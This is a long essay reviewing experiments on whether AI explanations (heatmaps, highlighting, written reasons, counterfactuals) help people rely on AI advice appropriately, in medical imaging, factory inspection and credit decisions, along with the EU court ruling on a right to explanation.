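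Fok and Weld think explanations rarely work in the more traditionally hoped-for way, by helping people notice when the AI's reasons are bad and reject its advice. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so its advice looks sound. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the advice then makes a mistake. Even someone who correctly rejects the advice has learned only that the AI is unreliable in this case, and still has to solve the problem.

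If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than researchers usually assume. If the highlighted path through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, even if the AI didn't find the exit by following that path. The refused loan applicant's SHAP values are completely faithful to the bank's formula, but a loan officer can't tell from them whether the applicant would have repaid.

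The officer had no way to know that for certain, because repayment also depends on future events. Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose two applicants have identical files and the AI recommends approving both, but only one repays. By the usual definition, the officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although the officer couldn't have distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer followed the AI when it was likely to do better than the officer alone. This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. The choice of definition matters less in an experiment that gives two groups the same cases, because the chance outcomes are the same for both.

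The two accounts have more in common than the dispute suggests. The written maze directions could be fully checked but did not reduce over-reliance, so explanations have to be easy to check, not just possible to check. Fok and Weld accept this, and expect even a path covering 90% of the maze to be useful. The accounts differ more on incentives. According to the cost-benefit account, people will rely less on wrong advice when more is at stake. But if an explanation can't settle the question, studying it harder won't help, and people can only put the extra effort into doing the task themselves.

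### Explanations that take longer than the task

A recent experiment with a language model fits the cost-benefit account well, though it was not designed to test it. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4 supplied the advice, which was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a short written reason, highlighted words in the tutor's response, or both. Every participant judged 20 responses with each kind of help. The table averages the results for tutors and laypeople.

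| Help | Correct | Wrong on cases the AI got wrong | Seconds per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71% | 53% | 7 |
| Advice alone | 72% | 71% | 6 |
| Advice with highlighting | 73% | 72% | 12 |
| Advice with written reason | 74% | 77% | 11 |
| Advice with both | 75% | 78% | 12 |

The written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on how often they followed wrong advice. The small differences in people's accuracy with and without explanations could be due to chance, and in every case people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

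The explanations may have been of so little use because checking advice with them took longer than judging a case without help. People needed about seven seconds to judge a case on their own, but 11 or 12 when they had an explanation to read. The evidence on over-reliance is limited, though, because each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice per kind of help.

Effort may not be the only factor, however. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 people a price classification task with advice from an AI, and showed some of them feature attributions. They examined how often people who had the right answer switched to wrong advice. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more of this switching. Once the analysis accounted for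 these two attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong advice less often.

An explanation could therefore give people a better basis for criticising the advice while making them feel that they needn't bother. There were no comparable effects when people were wrong and the AI was right, so the explanations did little to get them to correct their own mistakes. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but only measured trust and responsibility, so they can't be sure these attitudes caused the switching.

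### Making people commit to an answer first

If people accept advice because it is less work, one remedy is to make them think before they can accept it, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. In the first, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's advice and explanation. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds to see them, and in the third, they had to click a button.

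Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. The explanation listed possible replacements, how similar each was in flavour and how much carbohydrate it would save. The results come from 199 people and combine the three versions of cognitive forcing, which did not differ significantly in overall performance.

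| | No AI | Explained advice straight away | Explained advice with cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance substantially, by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so improving from 8% to 27% on those should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by only one. The averages imply that when the advice was correct, people found the right ingredient in roughly 72% of meals if they saw the advice straight away, and in about 67% with cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing had made them more sceptical of all the advice, including the correct advice.

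Even with cognitive forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants people to use its product. Everyone with an AI also saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether cognitive forcing makes explanations more useful or just makes people more careful with any advice.

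The apartment experiments provide some further evidence for committing first. In the third of them, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew that a model would be involved, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

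Someone who first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and ends at $800,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. The weight was about the same for people who saw the two-input formula and people who saw the eight-input black box. It also made no difference whether the black box's predictions were said to come from a model or a human expert.

This time, however, people who saw the formula were no worse than others at correcting the model's errors on the unusual apartments. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms while making their first estimate. Another possible explanation is that participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction beforehand. Guessing it might have drawn the estimates of people who knew the formula towards the model's inflated price.

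Whether people benefit from an explanation may also depend on how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a questionnaire. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two of their earlier experiments to study this. In one, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 people screened job candidates. All saw the AI's prediction and confidence, along with either a feature attribution for that case or a more general summary of how the model decides, such as a rule.

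When the AI was right, feature attributions led more people to agree with it than general summaries did. The published odds imply that when the AI's confidence was low, people followed correct advice in 59% of cases with a feature attribution and 49% with a general summary. When its confidence was high, they did so in 81% and 73% of cases. The confidence figure therefore made a bigger difference than the kind of explanation. Neither experiment's data in this analysis include people who saw advice without an explanation.

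When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature attributions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. Cau and Spano conclude that systems should adapt their explanations to the user. This seems premature, because the result rests on 133 decisions and only just reached statistical significance. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper's text reports that over-reliance fell from 28% to 11% in the group with a low need for cognition, while the odds in its table imply rates above 60% in the job task, although the direction is the same.

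Another surprising result is that the people misled by the feature attributions were those who like thinking. They may have studied the attributions more closely and found them plausible, as a careful reader might with the film review's highlighted opening. If so, getting people to think harder about an explanation could backfire when the explanation doesn't let them check the answer.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

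Miller's 2023 proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, removes the recommendation altogether rather than delaying it. The person considers the options, and the system shows the evidence for and against each. The aim is to stop people from fixing on the AI's answer and looking only for reasons to accept it.

Suppose an applicant at the bank has an income of 50 and two late payments. The formula gives a score of exactly 1, so ordinary decision support would recommend approval and might explain it by the high income. An evaluative system would make no recommendation. It would show the loan officer that, compared with the average applicant, the income adds 0.4 to the score and the late payments subtract 0.75. The officer would see a serious case against the loan and might ask the applicant about the late payments before deciding.

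Fok and Weld regard evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing, and expect it to have the same drawback of demanding more effort. Bansal and colleagues considered a similar design in 2020 and warned that it might lose the time savings that are often the reason for using an AI.

Their own experiments included something close to this. Some participants saw evidence for the two most likely answers, for example the most positive words of a beer review in one colour and the most negative in another. Others saw evidence for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. When its confidence was below the threshold, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with the AI less often than people who saw evidence only for its answer. A designer would want this, since the AI made most of its mistakes in those cases.

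However, final accuracy did not improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one, and knowing that the AI may be wrong helps little on a law-school question with four options. Participants also rated explanations of both answers as less useful than the other kinds. But these systems still displayed a recommendation, which may have influenced people before they considered the other answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about evaluative AI.

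The verification account suggests that evaluative AI will help more with some decisions than with others. In the film example, highlighting the reviewer's conclusion as well as the enthusiastic opening would probably have revealed the AI's mistake. The loan officer would have a more balanced view of the file but still could not check whether the applicant will repay.

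## Clinicians and factory inspectors shown heatmaps

Most people in these online experiments had no training in the task and little to lose by getting it wrong. Clinicians and factory inspectors have experience and are responsible for the result, so explanations might help them more. Much of their work is examining images, and an AI's output for an image is usually explained with a heatmap. In one large experiment, heatmaps did almost nothing to stop hospital clinicians from following a biased model, but in another, they helped workers at an electronics factory make far fewer mistakes.

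### A pneumonia model that relied on bones

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical software to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible, in the hope that clinicians will notice when an AI gives bad advice, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university tested whether this works and published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

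The study's 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each worked through nine cases of acute respiratory failure, judging whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. As The Hospitalist describes, the first two cases came without AI, to measure how well participants did alone. Six came with an AI's ratings of the three diagnoses, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

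Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers deliberately biased others. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to participants as a pneumonia model. Age affects how bones look on an X-ray, for example through their density, so the heatmaps highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, which the heatmaps left almost blank. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

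Without AI, participants were right in 73% of their judgments. The table shows how much this changed with each kind of help.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

A clinician who ignored the biased model would have stayed at about 73% accuracy, so most of the lost accuracy was not recovered even with the heatmaps. Healthcare Dive reports that the two percentage points clinicians did recover could be due to chance. The biased models mainly led participants to diagnose diseases that the patients did not have.

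One likely reason is that participants were not looking for a bias. Two-thirds did not know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. They were much like the people in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments who were not warned about spurious signals. Clinicians also can't tell from a highlighted collarbone alone that the model is using age. To work that out, they have to know what the colours mean, find it odd that the colours are outside the lungs, and think of something about a patient that can be inferred from bones.

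The participants were also not specialists in reading X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better, that their participants were younger than average, and that an online survey differs from work on a ward. A clinician on a ward, though, would probably have even less time to think about a heatmap.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps on people doing their usual work. In 2021, they asked the available workers on one shift at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, to inspect photographs of 200 printed circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject all 200, about ten seconds a board, which is a realistic pace for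 the factory. The results cover 9,600 decisions by 48 workers, who had almost 14 years of experience on average.

All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. The researchers told them that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. Twenty-two workers, chosen at random, got no explanation of the score. The other 26 also saw a heatmap that coloured the suspicious parts of the board.

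Because most of the boards were faultless, someone who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. By this measure, approving everything scores only 50%. The AI on its own correctly classified 169 of the 172 faultless boards and 26 of the 28 defective ones, so its balanced accuracy was (98.3% + 92.9%) ÷ 2 = 95.6%.

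Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 96.3% for workers who also saw the heatmap. In the published version of the paper, Senoner and colleagues report a gain of 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. The median error rate with heatmaps was about a fifth of the rate without them. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the other group, and both groups took about five seconds a board. The analysis left out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had seen only the score, but including them would have made the gain slightly larger. Siemens funded one of the researchers.

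The same researchers ran two more experiments. In one, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions, a possible sign of cancer, in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion. In the other, 288 people hired online inspected the Siemens boards. The table compares all three experiments.

| | Factory workers | Online participants | Radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% |
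| Balanced accuracy, score only | 88.6% | 81.4% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed, score only | 93.5% | 92.9% | 72.4% |
| Right advice followed, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected, score only | 86.4% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| Wrong advice rejected, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 79.1% | 50.8% |

In the factory, the heatmaps led workers both to follow more of the AI's right advice and to reject more of its wrong advice, which few experiments have achieved. The heatmaps helped mainly because workers overruled the AI less often when it was right. They followed 98.6% of its right advice instead of 93.5%, a difference of about ten boards per worker. They also rejected 96.9% of its wrong advice instead of 86.4%, but the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so this amounts to about half a board per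 worker.

The radiologists also followed more of the correct advice when they had a heatmap, but they rejected less of the wrong advice. This looks like the general push towards agreement in the used-car experiment. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from the lesion-free X-rays. The balanced accuracies imply that radiologists saw a lesion in 32% of these when they had only the score, and in 23% when they also had a heatmap. The AI raised a false alarm on only three of the 43 lesion-free X-rays, so radiologists who agreed with it more often were bound to raise fewer themselves. Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with heatmaps were better at following correct predictions and at overruling wrong ones, but only the factory inspectors were better at overruling wrong ones.

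Senoner and colleagues also suggest why Jabbour's team found a benefit of only 1.5 points from heatmaps for the accurate model. Participants had seen biased models in the same experiment, which may have made them trust the AI less. This is possible, but participants who had lost trust should also have been harder to mislead, and the biased models still lowered their performance by nine points.

### Explaining the model or showing where to look

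The hospital and factory heatmaps look alike, but people could do different things with them. At Siemens, the AI scored each photograph by its similarity to pictures of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where they differed. A worker could compare the coloured spot with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing, without understanding anything about the model.

The heatmap on the biased pneumonia model was arguably the better explanation, because it showed that the model relied on the wrong thing. But a doctor can't tell whether a patient has pneumonia by examining a collarbone. This fits the verification account from the online experiments, that explanations help when they let people check the answer itself. The online participants gained 6.3 points from the Siemens heatmaps, nearly as much as the factory workers, which suggests that checking the marked spot took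 little expertise.

If a heatmap helps by showing people where to look, a mark made without a model should help too. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) provides good evidence that it does. Participants, mostly young adults from a university's volunteer pool, checked photographs of a chocolate mould with 81 bars for a small fault. Before each photograph, a message told them whether the AI considered the chocolate faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves, without using any AI.

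They ran the experiment twice, each time with 30 people. The table gives the errors from the second run, which used only fractures, the hardest kind of fault to see.

| Situation | Errors with message only | Errors with message and boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reports a fault, box is on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI reports a fault, box is in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| AI misses a fault, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
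| AI reports a fault that does not exist, box is on intact chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| AI correctly reports no fault, no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Correctly placed boxes almost eliminated errors, although they explained nothing about any model, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled errors. The other differences could be due to chance.

When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict was right and only the explanation was wrong. Participants looked inside the box, saw intact chocolate and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that participants with a misplaced box spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould and looked at the actual fault in 54% of cases, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when they had no box. Fok and Weld had warned that people might reject correct advice because the reason given for it was bad, and participants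 shown misplaced boxes did so more than half the time.

Müller and colleagues describe the same problem in older research on computer aids for reading medical images. In one study of mammography, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients with cancer did not have it. In another, closed circles around suspected tumours drew more attention than broken outlines did, so readers found more of the tumours inside them but missed more elsewhere.

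This trade is worthwhile only if the marks are right often enough. In the chocolate experiment, 70 of every 85 boxes on moulds with a fault were in the right place, and the boxes cut errors across all photographs from 24.3% to 12.5%. The first two rows of the table imply that, on moulds where the AI has correctly reported a fault, boxes reduce errors if more than about 45% of them are in the right place. People would probably learn to ignore boxes that were wrong that often, so the real threshold may be different. For tumours, an average error rate is a poor guide, because missing one is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

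A heatmap can mark the wrong place even if the model isn't faulty, because attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Senoner and colleagues compared three methods on the chest X-rays for which their AI predicted a lesion. The heatmaps they had shown to radiologists correlated at 0.92 with those from one alternative method and at 0.63 with those from the other. They considered all three similar, but at a correlation of 0.63 the brightest spot could still be in a different place, and a radiologist looking for a small lesion may look mainly at that spot.

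### Ten sonographers' offices, ten different responses

Heatmaps don't show what a model found in the places they highlight, so Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, added example images. Their model estimates the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of it with parts of images from its training data. It then shows those training images, with heatmaps, as its explanation. This resembles a clinician's reasoning that a foetus is probably 30 weeks old because it looks like others of that age.

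Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor in the UK estimated the foetus's age in 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the explanation as well. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation. The improvement from the estimate was clear, but the further improvement from the explanation could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. They normally work out a foetus's age from measurements and had no training in judging it by eye.

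Clinicians differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate both times. Some clinicians became less accurate when they saw explanations. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, so they seem to have had some idea of the explanations' effect. But with only ten people, even a strong correlation is uncertain.

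Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, using a definition better suited to estimates than to yes-or-no answers. They counted a decision as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's own, or did not rely on it when it was worse. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference that again could be due to chance. Explanations made clinicians slightly more confident in their own answers but did not increase their trust in the model, and may have increased their distrust. Participants' average agreement that they would use such a model at work fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale by the end of the study. Some had found the explanations very confusing, and the researchers suspect that the model's way of comparing images did not match how sonographers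 judge them.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. The researchers trained it on images in which dermatologists had marked the features that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Its explanation named such a feature and marked where it was. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone, then the same images again with the explanation.

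The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with unexplained advice and 82.7% with explanations. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Half of each dermatologist's images showed melanomas, so one more correct answer raises a person's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, and the average gain is less than half a correct answer per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As in the ultrasound study, experience did not predict who would benefit.

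All the dermatologists saw the unexplained advice first, so some of the gain could come from having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have already seen. But a second attempt can go better even if the person doesn't remember the first. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have removed this doubt.

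An earlier study with a similar model found no clear gain in accuracy over unexplained advice. The researchers give several possible reasons for the difference, including that the newer study used a more accurate model and asked participants fewer questions. The earlier study also showed dermatologists every explanation the model produced, even those with low confidence, while the newer one showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. That would fit Miller's point that people prefer a few well-chosen causes to a complete list, but the study was not designed to test it.

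### The quality of the wider evidence

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. At the last stage of selection, they excluded 90 other papers, mainly because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They conclude that this research is expanding but "remains methodologically fragile".

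The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed it was, and any study with ten to 19 as having a moderate risk at best. They admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. Still, caution about a result from five clinicians seems right, given how differently the ten in the ultrasound study responded.

According to the review, heatmaps and other feature attributions tend to improve clinicians' opinions of an AI, but their effect on decisions is less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts, like those for the sonographers and dermatologists, more often improved both. This is only weak evidence that one type is better, because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and participants. In Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, which used examples, most of the benefit came from the model's estimate,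 which cut the average error by 7.8 days. Adding the explanation cut it by another 1.4 days.

A broader review of how clinicians work with AI, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), supports this impression. In 76 of the 87 studies that compared people alone with people using an AI, the results favoured using the AI. The review found that explanations and displays of uncertainty, covered in 53 studies, had both positive and negative effects.

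### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues had already argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations give false hope to people who want safe medical AI. They recommended thorough validation instead, as "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). A model can be validated internally, on new cases from the places that supplied its training data, or externally, on cases from elsewhere.

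According to this argument, a doctor wants an explanation mainly to know whether the AI's advice is safe to follow. A heatmap of a single X-ray can't establish this, because the doctor is likely to assume the model had a good medical reason for relying on the highlighted patch. Testing the model on thousands of patients with known diagnoses directly measures how often it is right, and for which patients. Doctors already accept this kind of evidence for drugs, and they prescribe some based on clinical trials without fully knowing how they work.

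External validation showed that the skin cancer model's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on new images from the sources of its training data to 76.9% on images from a clinic that had contributed no training images. No dermatologist could have discovered this drop by reading explanations one at a time. Validation would also have exposed the biased pneumonia model, which would have raised many false alarms when tested on patients over 80 without pneumonia. Jabbour recommends that researchers validate models carefully to find such biases before hospitals use them.

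Validation, however, depends on having correct diagnoses to compare the model's with. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of data in which doctors have often failed to diagnose heart failure in women. A model trained on these data could learn that women are at lower risk. If the test data contain the same missed diagnoses, the model will seem accurate because it repeats the doctors' mistakes. An explanation showing that the model relies on the patient's sex might alert someone to the problem. But the hospital experiment suggests that such explanations should go to developers who are looking for this kind of problem, rather than to a clinician with a patient waiting.

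Another reply is that validation measures a model's average performance under test conditions. Senoner and colleagues point out that even a very accurate inspection system can go wrong because of dust or a change in lighting. A worker who sees the heatmap highlight a speck of dust can correct the mistake immediately, while a validation report from the previous year is no help with that board. This reply works for the factory because the worker can recognise dust. It is less convincing for the chest X-rays, where heatmaps did not make radiologists better at catching the AI's mistakes.

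The Siemens experiment also shows that an accurate model is not enough if people don't follow it. The AI alone reached 95.6%, but experienced workers who saw only its score reached 88.6%, mostly because they overruled it when it was right. Heatmaps closed this gap. A supporter of validation could answer that the workers might have overruled the AI less if they had known how accurate it was. Nobody told them or the radiologists this, so the experiments can't show how much of the heatmaps' benefit a single sentence about the AI's test results would have provided.

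## People refused credit by an automated decision

Someone whose application a bank or phone company has refused can look for mistakes in the data, ask a person to reconsider, or change something and apply again, but cannot overrule the AI as an inspector at the Siemens factory could. An explanation is therefore mainly useful to them if it helps with one of those three things. Laws in the European Union and the United States entitle many of these applicants to an explanation but leave much open about what it should contain, a question one Austrian customer waited more than five years to have answered.

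### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged, through an automated assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

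The company had told her very little. She knew her score and that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, so she should have got the contract by the company's explanation.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since the ruling. She took the city to court as well, and this second court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert's list had four items:

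- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let CK check that all this was true, the company would also have had to list the scores, presumably mostly other people's, that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought the right to information would be useless without some way to check, because a company could give a false explanation. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required.

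### What the Court of Justice required

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that emphasize importance. The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it is worth having. The court decided that all these meanings apply together.

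The CJEU then considered what the information is for. People have the right to put their point of view and to contest an automated decision, and they can't do either properly without knowing the reasons for it. The court concluded that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand "how" the company used the data. A company can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that its system is too complicated.

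A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments give this some support, since the formula with eight inputs seemed to confuse people. The formula with two inputs helped them, though. The bank's formula from the loan example is just as short, and the CJEU rejected only complex formulas, so the bank's might well count as intelligible.

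The CJEU also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the CJEU only allowed such explanations and did not require them. A single counterfactual may not satisfy the rest of the judgment. If a company scores people by income, address and sex but tells them only what income would have been enough, they don't learn that it used their address and sex.

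The explanation CK received contradicted the decision. The CJEU held that if the phone operator had received a different profile from the one she had seen, she was entitled to see that profile too, and Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the two differed. In effect, the words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to the calculation used, not merely plausible.

However, a person who receives a short, clear explanation cannot tell whether it is faithful. The expert's list was meant to solve this problem, but it was long and technical. The CJEU instead gave most of the checking to public bodies. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see. The person should still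 learn something. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU found that law incompatible with the GDPR.

This protects people who go to court, but few would spend years there over a €10 phone contract. Even CK did not get her explanation from the CJEU, which interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score, but the phone operator had refused the contract, so each might have said the other made the decision. A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA had already dealt with this problem. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

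### Searching for the nearest approval

A company that wants to tell people what change would have led to a different result has to choose one change out of many. The usual method is to search for an altered version of the applicant whom the model would approve and who differs from the real one as little as possible:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 1

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the altered applicant, d is the distance between them, and 1 is the bank's threshold for approval.

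The refused applicant from the loan example has an income of 30 thousand pounds, two late payments and a score of 0.2, and would need another 0.8. Each extra thousand pounds of income adds 0.04, and each late payment removed adds 0.5. Late payments come in whole numbers, which leaves three possible changes. The applicant could keep both late payments and earn 20 thousand pounds more, have one late payment and earn 7.5 thousand more, or have none and earn the same.

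To say which of these is nearest, the bank has to compare pounds with late payments. A common solution is to divide each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants and add up the results:

d = (change in income ÷ spread of income) + (change in late payments ÷ spread of late payments)

Suppose the spread of late payments is 1, so each late payment counts as 1 in the distance. The table shows the distances for three possible income spreads (in thousands of pounds).

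| Change that would have earned approval | Income spread 15 | Income spread 10 | Income spread 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 thousand more income | **1.33** | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| One fewer late payment and 7.5 thousand more income | 1.50 | **1.75** | 2.50 |
| Two fewer late payments | 2.00 | 2.00 | **2.00** |

With a spread of 15, the bank would tell the applicant they needed a higher income. With a spread of 10, it would mention income and a late payment, and with a spread of 5, only the late payments. The explanation changes at spreads of 12.5 and 7.5. The applicant, the formula and the threshold are the same in all three columns.

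The spread also depends on how the bank measures it. If five applicants have incomes of 15, 25, 30, 40 and 90 thousand, the standard deviation is about 26 thousand, and the software would recommend more income. Wachter and colleagues instead use the median absolute deviation. The median income is 30 thousand, the five incomes differ from it by 15, 5, 0, 10 and 60 thousand, and the median difference is 10 thousand. By this measure, the nearest approval has one fewer late payment and 7.5 thousand more income. The two measures differ mainly because of the one applicant who earns 90 thousand.

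Another choice is whether to add the changes as they are or square them first. With a spread of 15, squaring gives 1.78 for the higher income alone and 1.25 for the mixed change, so the mixed change counts as smaller. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so it tends to spread the difference over several inputs. Adding the changes without squaring tends to alter fewer inputs, which makes the explanation shorter.

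These choices determine whether the bank's letter is about the applicant's salary or their payment record. None of them is wrong, and an applicant would be unlikely to think to ask about them.

### True statements that the applicant can't use

All three candidates are true, but none helps much. Few people can raise their income by two-thirds before they apply again, and nobody can undo a late payment. Developers can set the software to exclude past events, which leaves only the answer of 20 thousand more income. The bank would then not mention the late payments, although they account for more of the gap between this applicant and the average one than income does.

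That would be a serious omission for someone who wants to contest the refusal, because a mistaken record of a late payment can be corrected. If one of the applicant's two late payments never happened, correcting the record would not be enough by itself, but a corrected record and an income of 37.5 would be. The mixed answer describes exactly what this applicant needs, though someone who really did pay late twice could meet only the income condition.

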